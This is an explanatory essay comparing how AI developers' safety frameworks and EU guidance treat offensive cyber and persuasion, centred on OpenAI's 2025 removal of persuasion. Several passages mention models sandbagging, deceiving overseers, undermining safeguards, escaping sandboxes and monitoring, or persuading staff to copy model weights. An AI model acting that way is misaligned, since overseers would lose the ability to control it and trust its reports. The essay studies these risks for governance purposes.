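# Why offensive cyber stayed in AI developers' safety frameworks after OpenAI dropped persuasion

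## How did the first frameworks treat hacking and persuasion?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and says what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI published its first, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and labelled it a beta. It covered, among other things, offensive cyber (using a model to break into or attack computer systems) and persuasion (using a model to change what people believe or do). In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2, which kept offensive cyber and dropped persuasion. The two subjects had entered the field together, and for most of the time the beta was in force, OpenAI gave its models higher risk ratings for persuasion than for offensive cyber.

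These frameworks depend on dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much harm a model could help cause if someone pushed it to, rather than how it behaves in ordinary use. For hacking, testers might give the model a deliberately vulnerable server and see whether it breaks in. For persuasion, they might show people the model's arguments and check whether their opinions change. Because testers want to find the worst case, they often use a version of the model without the safety training that would make it refuse.

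A test result has consequences only when it meets a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers safeguards. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company studies a field such as cybersecurity, identifies the main ways a model could cause harm there, and works out the minimum ability a model would need to do so. It then runs "early warning" tests, which should alert it some way before a model reaches a threshold, and aims to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. When a test gives a warning, the company follows a response plan that includes security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and controls on the released product, such as trained refusals, filters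 and monitoring for misuse. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the company pauses deployment or development, or adds checks to make sure the model does not reach the threshold without them. One of the framework's cyber thresholds is the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure, but the framework has no threshold for persuasion.

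### The two categories in 2023

Seven months before OpenAI's beta, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for capabilities that could do harm on an extreme scale. Its contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, so its nine-entry list is a reasonable guide to what people at the leading developers were worried about at the time. The cyber-offence entry covers finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, evading detection, and slipping subtle bugs into other people's software. The persuasion and manipulation entry covers shaping people's beliefs (even towards untruths), promoting narratives, and convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. Deception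 and political strategy have their own entries. The paper does not rank hacking above persuasion or the reverse.

The paper counted a risk as "extreme" if it could do enough physical or economic damage, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested a threshold of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk could also qualify by disrupting the social and political order, with examples including war between states and a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. A model that was very good at persuasion could plausibly qualify through its political effects alone.

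Small-scale testing had started in both areas. OpenAI and its outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cybersecurity operations before its release, and Google DeepMind was working on Make-me-say, a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting human to say a particular word. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, possibly leading to "very strange outcomes".

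### The beta framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set up four Tracked Categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research. OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision, and promised to look for further categories.

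Each category had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI rated every model twice, before and after safeguards (in its terms, pre-mitigation and post-mitigation). OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if those ratings were all High or lower. A rating of High before safeguards in any category also required the company to strengthen its security against theft of the model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, which the board could overrule.

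The definitions for hacking and persuasion, in shortened form, ran as follows.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers with side tasks such as translation or data analysis, but cannot carry out meaningful parts of an attack | Produces content about as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Makes operators much more productive (for example, a more than twofold time saving) at key tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack | Matches typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary stranger |
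| High | Finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and executes novel attacks on well-defended targets from a bare goal | Can convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest |

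Unlike the persuasion scale, the cyber scale is based on the bottlenecks in an attacker's work. OpenAI reasoned that carrying out an attack is a scarce skill, learned mostly from experience, so a model becomes dangerous as it speeds up skilled people and then replaces them. It left finding vulnerabilities out of its definition of Low because it thought that, at that stage, more of the harm came from building and using exploits. It also gave little weight to weak exploits that anyone could already buy cheaply. A model would reach High if it could produce rare and valuable exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything.

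The persuasion scale reflects how much human effort persuasion takes. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot, and OpenAI's examples were a one-to-one grassroots conversation and a highly polished podcast. A model that matches a given standard of human persuasion can produce anything up to that standard with almost no human effort, which is why a model that only matched ordinary writing was rated Medium. An average op-ed changes little, but a campaign that can produce unlimited op-eds and personal conversations has the equivalent of a huge, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or fraud. Low carried little concern for the same reason, since the world is already full of bad articles and more of them would hardly matter.

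A weakness in the argument is that cheap production is only part of an influence campaign. Somebody still has to get the material to people who will pay attention to it and trust it. The definitions don't cover distribution, a gap OpenAI returned to in 2025.

Persuasion was also a wider category than its name suggests, since OpenAI included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). The beta's sample scorecard, which used invented results for illustration, had tests of political articles, charity appeals, a phishing email aimed at employees, an attempt to get staff to run code with a hidden backdoor, and an attempt to talk them into copying the model's weights to a new location. Several of these could have gone under security instead. The cybersecurity category also overlapped with persuasion, as its rationale for the Medium level mentions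 Russian disinformation groups that use phishing and purchased tools.

Persuasion fitted less well with the framework's definition of catastrophic risk, which covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. This resembles the definition that Shevlane and colleagues had used, but without the separate criterion of social and political disruption. Hacking meets it fairly easily, because an attack on military or industrial systems can kill people and destroy wealth directly. For High persuasion, OpenAI worried that a model could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes. A manipulated election is a serious harm, but it would be catastrophic in OpenAI's sense only if it led to deaths or enormous losses, and the beta does not explain how it would. The connection is easier to see at Critical, where OpenAI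 imagined a weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative, but the mismatch was already present sixteen months before the category was dropped.

### The scores from 2024 to early 2025

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release and describe its testing. The table gives the ratings for five systems released in the year before version 2.

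| System | Release | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | CBRN | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 (card) | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low |
| o1 | Late 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

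*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critical analysis of version 2, reports o1's Medium ratings. o1's Low ratings in cybersecurity and autonomy follow from later system cards. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, as the first to reach Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI's card for the reasoning model o3-mini (2025) calls it the first to reach Medium on autonomy.

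Persuasion was therefore rated a higher risk than cybersecurity in four of the five systems and an equal risk in the fifth. GPT-4o's overall rating came from persuasion alone, because the beta set a model's overall risk at that of its worst category. Persuasion only narrowly reached that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model's articles and chatbot conversations were more persuasive than professional human writing in only three of twelve comparisons and not in aggregate, and that its voice mode was rated Low. By January 2025, OpenAI described o3-mini as persuasive at a human level, but not better than top human writers and not at the High risk level.

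These ratings don't show that the models were more dangerous as persuaders than as hackers, because Medium meant different things in the two categories. In persuasion it meant matching ordinary human content, which language models do rather easily, while in cybersecurity it meant substantially speeding up people with a scarce skill. Nothing in the beta makes the two levels equal in expected harm. A Medium rating also didn't activate any of the framework's gates. *GPT-4o System Card*, a commentary on the GPT-4o release with the same title as OpenAI's document, complained that the High thresholds were alarmingly high and that the Medium ones did not matter at all. This is right about the rules for release, but the rating had some effect in practice. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI linked heightened monitoring for persuasion to the Medium rating. Its newer reasoning models had also learned to refuse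 some political persuasion tasks.

The trend in test scores gives a stronger reason to keep cyber than the risk ratings do. OpenAI tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a purposely vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-4o solved none of the university-level challenges, the reasoning model o3-mini solved 21%, and deep research solved 55% without web access. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI changed some of the challenges and allowed GPT-4o ten attempts at each task and the later models twelve, but those changes are unlikely to explain so large a rise. The gain was not uniform across models, since GPT-4.5, which was not built as a reasoning model, solved 16%, although its system card is dated two days after the one for deep research. In OpenAI's main comparison of the models' persuasiveness with that of humans,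 GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that hacking scores kept rising, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, by which time OpenAI was preparing for each new model as though it could reach the High level.

OpenAI had also begun to doubt what its persuasion rating meant. In the deep research card, OpenAI rated the system Medium but said it was too slow, costly and wordy for a mass campaign, which undercuts the scale's assumption that content would be nearly free. The company added that real influence operations depend on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure, and that it was reconsidering its approach. OpenAI (2025) repeated the point in the GPT-4.5 card. Less than two months later, OpenAI's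 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies and to investigations of misuse. The first card under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, lists three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion did not follow its models' risk ratings. Its models looked least risky in cybersecurity, yet it kept that category. From o1 onwards, its models received the same ratings for CBRN as for persuasion, but OpenAI kept the biological and chemical part of CBRN. It did so even though it expected models to reach High there in the near future, so it is hard to argue that it simply dropped whatever was about to hold up a release. The ratings don't show whether OpenAI was considering where each capability was heading or something they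 did not measure.

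## What did OpenAI change in April 2025, and what reasons did it give?

OpenAI used a loose test to choose the beta's categories. Together, they were supposed to act as tripwires for any catastrophe the company could reasonably imagine. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses five written criteria instead. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets all five. OpenAI then measures that capability for each covered release and prepares safeguards in advance.

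OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the criteria. Meta (2025) had published four criteria two months earlier, and much of the wording is nearly the same.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | The same, plus at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate |
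| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | No such criterion |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm | "Catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using earlier tools (for example, those of 2021) | The same, but compared with existing tools |
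| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it | Nearly identical |

A risk needs to meet only one half of the last criterion. If harm builds slowly and can be undone, a developer can release a model, watch what happens and respond. It can't do that with an engineered pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body that includes OpenAI, similarly singles out fast or irreversible risks because developers tend not to get enough warning to react.

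Meta had used its criteria to choose two fields, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and said it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across many theoretical risks. OpenAI was therefore borrowing criteria from a company whose own list did not include persuasion. OpenAI added the measurability criterion, although Meta's requirement that testers be able to simulate a scenario is similar.

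### The bar for harm

The severity criterion changed least from the beta. Version 2 keeps the beta's financial threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. For harm to people, it has thousands of deaths or grave injuries where the beta had "many individuals". The new wording is more exact and may be slightly narrower, since "many" could mean fewer than thousands and the beta's "severe harm" covers psychological injury more easily than "grave injury" does. OpenAI describes this as a deliberately high bar, but it had tracked persuasion for sixteen months under almost the same one, so a higher bar alone can't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion.

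The way OpenAI applied the bar changed more. The beta's categories only had to cover the possible catastrophes together, whereas version 2 requires a causal path from each individual capability to severe harm. A capability that matters mainly as one of several contributors to a disaster, such as propaganda that helps to start a war, therefore fit the beta more easily than it fits version 2. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for dropping persuasion, though it would be a reasonable one, and it accepted a rather indirect path to harm in another category.

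### Where the old categories went

Under Version 2, OpenAI can give a second, lower status, called Research Category, to capabilities that fail the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". For these, it promises to develop the threat models, improve the science of measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

| Area in the beta | Place in version 2 | OpenAI's reason |
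|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Attacks at scale and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Lower barriers to making and using weapons |
| AI research by models (part of model autonomy) | Tracked, as AI self-improvement | Progress could accelerate rapidly and become hard to control |
| Acting alone over long periods, and self-replication (parts of model autonomy) | Research | Threat models not yet mature enough |
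| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Not possible to study fully outside classified settings; large physical barriers |
| Persuasion | Neither | Does not fit the criteria |

OpenAI also created two new Research Categories, for models that deliberately underperform on tests ("sandbagging") and for models that undermine the safeguards placed on them.

The nuclear demotion is a useful comparison because OpenAI explained it properly. Basic information about weapon design is public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, and a builder must also obtain fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It said it would consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk and would keep building and testing safeguards against dangerous weapons queries. Nuclear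 risk clearly meets the severity criterion. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion it fails, but these reasons point to measurability, with some doubt about plausibility because of the physical barriers.

OpenAI demoted parts of autonomy to Research Categories, saying that the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication were not yet mature enough, but that both areas justified more research and could qualify later. If persuasion's problem had been poor measurement or an undeveloped threat model, making it a Research Category would have suited it too. OpenAI had been running and publishing persuasion tests since GPT-4o, and a Research Category exists partly to improve such tests. That status also would not have committed OpenAI to holding back a release because of a persuasion score.

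OpenAI treated AI self-improvement more generously than persuasion. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Reaching that threshold injures nobody in itself, but OpenAI worries that faster research could lead to a rapid rise in capabilities that people struggle to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. It defends the category as a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable" risk, citing three of its five criteria. Persuasion could also lead to severe harm indirectly, for example through a war or the collapse of a government, but OpenAI did not discuss whether indirect harm of this kind would count.

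OpenAI also did not remove everything in the beta's persuasion category, which had included tests of deception and social engineering. Version 2 keeps social engineering only in its definition of long-range autonomy, which describes a model that carries out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, tricking people when it needs to. It also lists deception as one of the ways a model might undermine its safeguards. OpenAI therefore still worried about models that manipulate people as a step in some other dangerous plan, but it no longer treated a model's influence on the public as a danger for the framework to cover.

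### The new cyber thresholds

In version 2, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might do so by automating either whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that real attackers could use. The emphasis has moved from the beta's rare and valuable exploits towards the volume of attacks. OpenAI worries that automation could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

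The Critical threshold became somewhat easier to reach. The beta required exploits of unknown flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI barely changed the other route to Critical, which is devising and executing novel attacks from only a high-level goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That ability meets the 2025 wording but would not have met the beta's requirement to cover all software projects.

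In his newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the cyber thresholds reworded but essentially unchanged, and still worried that the High threshold was too high. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that High depends on automation, though a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. The beta framework's Medium level, which gave a twofold time saving as an example, would have covered such a model. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in version 2, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Every persuasion rating OpenAI had published was Medium, so even if version 2 had kept the category, readers would probably have learned only that each model was below High.

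OpenAI also found a new reason to care about hacking. A model that could both hack and act alone for long periods might get around the sandboxes and monitoring used to contain it, and OpenAI would then lose the ability to track and reduce other risks. For this reason, cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which OpenAI's High threshold triggers safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) when the company uses the model widely internally. This argument would justify keeping cyber even if criminals and hostile states never used OpenAI's models. It applies less directly to persuasion, but a model could also escape control by persuading an employee to help it, a risk the beta's sample tests had covered.

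### OpenAI's case on persuasion

OpenAI explained its removal of persuasion only in one short passage and a change log entry. It cited the criteria, society's role in dealing with persuasion, and its other policies.

OpenAI says that the framework focuses on risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't say which criteria they fail. The reference to severe harms suggests severity, but "criteria" is plural, so there may be others. The passage also has no threat model, no estimate of harm and no discussion of the beta's claim that a highly persuasive model could be a weapon for controlling nation-states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, gave OpenAI 50% for justifying its exclusions. It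 says OpenAI explained the nuclear decision but should also say which criteria persuasion does not fit and why.

OpenAI's second argument is that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples are its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for recording where media came from, and its support for Florida and California legislation on the provenance of AI content. These measures could help people recognise a fake photograph or recording, but they would do little about a chatbot that changes someone's mind in a long conversation, particularly if the person already knows it is a chatbot.

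The need for society's help is also a poor reason to stop tracking a risk, because OpenAI still tracks other risks that it expects to need such help. Its guidelines for a model with High cyber capability include contributing to better cyberdefence policies and tools, and those for Critical biological capability include contributing to pandemic preparedness. Both of these public measures are in addition to OpenAI's own tests and safeguards.

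The remaining argument is that other policies will address persuasion risks "outside the Preparedness Framework", as OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), puts it. OpenAI cites its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse such as influence operations, and says it will keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. Such policies can reduce misuse, but they don't commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a model is before releasing it, or to acting if the result is alarming.

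OpenAI could still run such tests. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* compares version 2 with a published list of 24 kinds of AI risk. It lists disinformation and influence at scale, as well as fraud and targeted manipulation, among the many risks that OpenAI may evaluate under version 2 but is not asked to.

### Reactions

Opinions outside the company were divided, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Some of the criticism had little to do with persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, but he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests on fine-tuned models. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe, was fairly neutral.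 He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its existing rules on development and use, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, was harsher. She argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and to those living under authoritarian governments. Danger to particular groups may justify protections, but it doesn't show that persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria. Her argument is an objection to a framework that only covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them. But OpenAI's persuasion ratings had stayed at Medium, and the company kept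 biology in its framework even though it expected its models to reach High there soon.

Mowshowitz made the most developed case for keeping persuasion. He accepted the demotion of nuclear risk and agreed that society or other teams at OpenAI could deal with many everyday persuasion problems. But he thought they could not deal with a model at the beta's Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and probably not with one at High. The only technical ground he could find for excluding persuasion was that its harms were neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He saw some sense in leaving out harms that people can fix once they begin, but the people who would have to stop harmful persuasion might themselves be persuaded not to.

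His argument depends on a degree of persuasive power that no model had shown in 2025. This is a weak objection, because no OpenAI model had reached High in cybersecurity either, and the framework exists to prepare for abilities models don't yet have. A bigger problem is that he doesn't explain how such a model would reach enough people, or overcome enough institutions, to prevent any correction. That gap makes persuasion a natural candidate for more research, and Mowshowitz was particularly unhappy that OpenAI had not even made it a Research Category.

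Stein-Perlman, who was critical of much of version 2, thought the removal "seems right". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception but less so about models changing people's views, which he thought had been OpenAI's focus. An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. He considered persuasion hard to test before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a weapons attack or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn also mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, which makes it hard to treat a high persuasion score as a warning sign in itself.

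OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal briefly defended the change in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), saying that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". The company's best defence would build on this by arguing that a framework that can delay a release should cover only dangers that a developer must deal with beforehand. Influence campaigns usually take time and need distribution, so investigators have a chance to find them and close the accounts involved. A model's ability to persuade is also hard to separate from its ability to explain and argue, which users want. On this view, dropping persuasion from the Tracked Categories was a sensible use of limited attention, even if OpenAI explained it badly.

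This reply works less well for the Research Categories, which exist for risks that might need a stronger response later. In 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a separate framework written for regulators, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Two months after version 2 appeared, the Frontier Model Forum listed the areas it saw consensus emerging on including in such frameworks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Persuasion was not on the list, which suggests that OpenAI's choice in 2025 was not unusual, although the Forum is not independent, since it is made up of OpenAI and five other developers.

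## Did other developers and regulators leave persuasion out too?

Of eight leading AI developers, only OpenAI has removed persuasion from a safety framework, partly because most of the others never included it. Google DeepMind added a narrower category, harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI's decision. European regulators had already listed harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks in their guidance for developers. More of the developers' frameworks cover hacking than persuasion, but not all of them cover hacking.

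METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The newest frameworks from the large American companies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in 2025, as did Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute that worked with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

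OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second framework for their legal duties. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes on its transparency pages.

| Framework | Date | Offensive cyber | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | April 2025 | Two thresholds | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Three tiers | Named as a risk, but with no tiers |
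| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Covered | Covered, according to Anthropic's description of July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | One threshold | One threshold, marked exploratory |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 2026 | Covered, as a source of catastrophic outcomes | None |
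| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Tracked | None |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | One threshold | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Covered, as a form of malicious use | No category of its own |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Warning lines and red lines | Warning lines and red lines |

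Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and still left persuasion out. In its announcement, Meta said the new version broadened the types of risk it evaluates, but the addition was loss of control, meaning models that escape human direction.

### Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that can help people with basic training make known weapons, and the other covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The remaining two thresholds cover misaligned models in high-stakes settings and models that can automate the work of top research teams. A model could therefore become extremely good at hacking without crossing any threshold, unless that skill helped it cross one of these four.

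Anthropic had earlier ranked cyber operations above persuasion, much as OpenAI later did. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations, but not persuasion, among the capabilities that needed more investigation and might call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

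The company now says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, meaning harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Mass manipulation could in principle destabilise a political system without killing anyone, so this definition doesn't exclude persuasion as clearly as OpenAI's, which is based on deaths and economic damage. The policy does mention manipulation as something a misaligned model might do. A developer can argue that its models are safe in high-stakes settings by providing evidence that they have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users.

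Anthropic still tests and restricts its models' hacking skills, even though its policy sets no threshold for them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports cyber tests separately from the risks in the policy, and Anthropic found the model substantially behind Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time. It gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive security work, then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also tests for influence operations outside the policy's thresholds. For Claude Opus 5, it evaluated whether the model would carry out such an operation autonomously and added multi-turn tests on election integrity.

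Anthropic's compliance framework covers both cyber offence and manipulation, but Anthropic seems to have added manipulation later. When it announced the framework in December 2025, shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 its description also included harmful manipulation. The longer list has the same subjects as the European Union's, so European law is the most likely reason for the addition, although Anthropic doesn't say so. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for offensive cyber operations, but its proposal for American law named them as one of four risks that developers should have to test for (Anthropic, 2026).

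### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's framework has had cyber thresholds since version 1.0 in May 2024. Version 3.0 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 kept that threshold's wording the following April.

A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the manipulation threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" by interacting with people in certain high-stakes settings, and when it is reasonable to expect additional harm at severe scale. In both cases, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

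The cyber threshold is broader than the 2024 one about enabling amateurs, since it applies to any attacker. The manipulation threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old persuasion scale. OpenAI's beta rated a model Medium for writing as persuasively as an ordinary op-ed, whatever the subject and whether or not readers acted on it. Google DeepMind requires large, repeatable changes in both belief and behaviour, in a high-stakes setting and through interaction with the model. A propagandist who used a model to write thousands of articles might do a lot of damage without clearly meeting this definition, because the readers would never interact with the model.

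The narrower wording addresses one objection to tracking persuasion, which is that most persuasion is harmless or useful. A model that talks people out of a conspiracy theory changes their beliefs but would not be expected to cause severe harm. However, Google DeepMind's framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so an outsider can't tell which conversations would count.

Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory" and explains that research into manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Both the threshold and the company's assessment of the risk may change substantially. Google DeepMind still connected the threshold to a rule about acceptable risk. Before releasing a model that had reached it, the company would have to review a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 also had exploratory thresholds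 for misalignment, but Google DeepMind described those as illustrative and did not connect them to any such rule.

Seven months later, version 3.1 replaced the misalignment thresholds with a regular threshold that has its own process for assessing and accepting risk, but manipulation stayed exploratory.

Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach its cyber threshold and those that reach its manipulation threshold. In version 3.1 this is "Security Level 2+", a basic standard plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. For cyber, the company argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. For manipulation, it argues that harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend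 itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI gave society's role as a reason for removing persuasion from its framework, and slow, reparable harm would also have failed its criteria. Google DeepMind accepted both points and used them to decide how strongly to protect a manipulative model's weights.

Neither of its thresholds contains a number. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the AI safety nonprofit's comparison of developers, describes Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds as qualitative too, and finds no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests. Manipulation may be the less mature field, but the cyber thresholds also leave a lot to the developer's judgement.

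Google DeepMind has done some work to make its manipulation threshold usable. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later connected its published manipulation experiments to the threshold.

### The European Union's list

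The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in its final version of 10 July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is a guide to demonstrating compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied.

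Developers who follow the chapter must look for systemic risks in their own models and always include CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't decide that manipulation fails its own criteria and leave it out, as OpenAI did with persuasion in version 2. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must also develop risk scenarios for each risk they identify, and their evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

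The Code's manipulation category covers strategically distorting what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It concerns models that influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Like Google DeepMind's threshold, it is narrower than persuasion in general.

The EU could include this category more easily than OpenAI could because the Code protects more than lives and property. Its overarching objective covers health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law, and environmental protection". If a model helped someone manipulate an election, the damage to democracy would itself count as harm, without proof that it led to thousands of deaths. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had similarly included social and political disruption in their definition of extreme risk.

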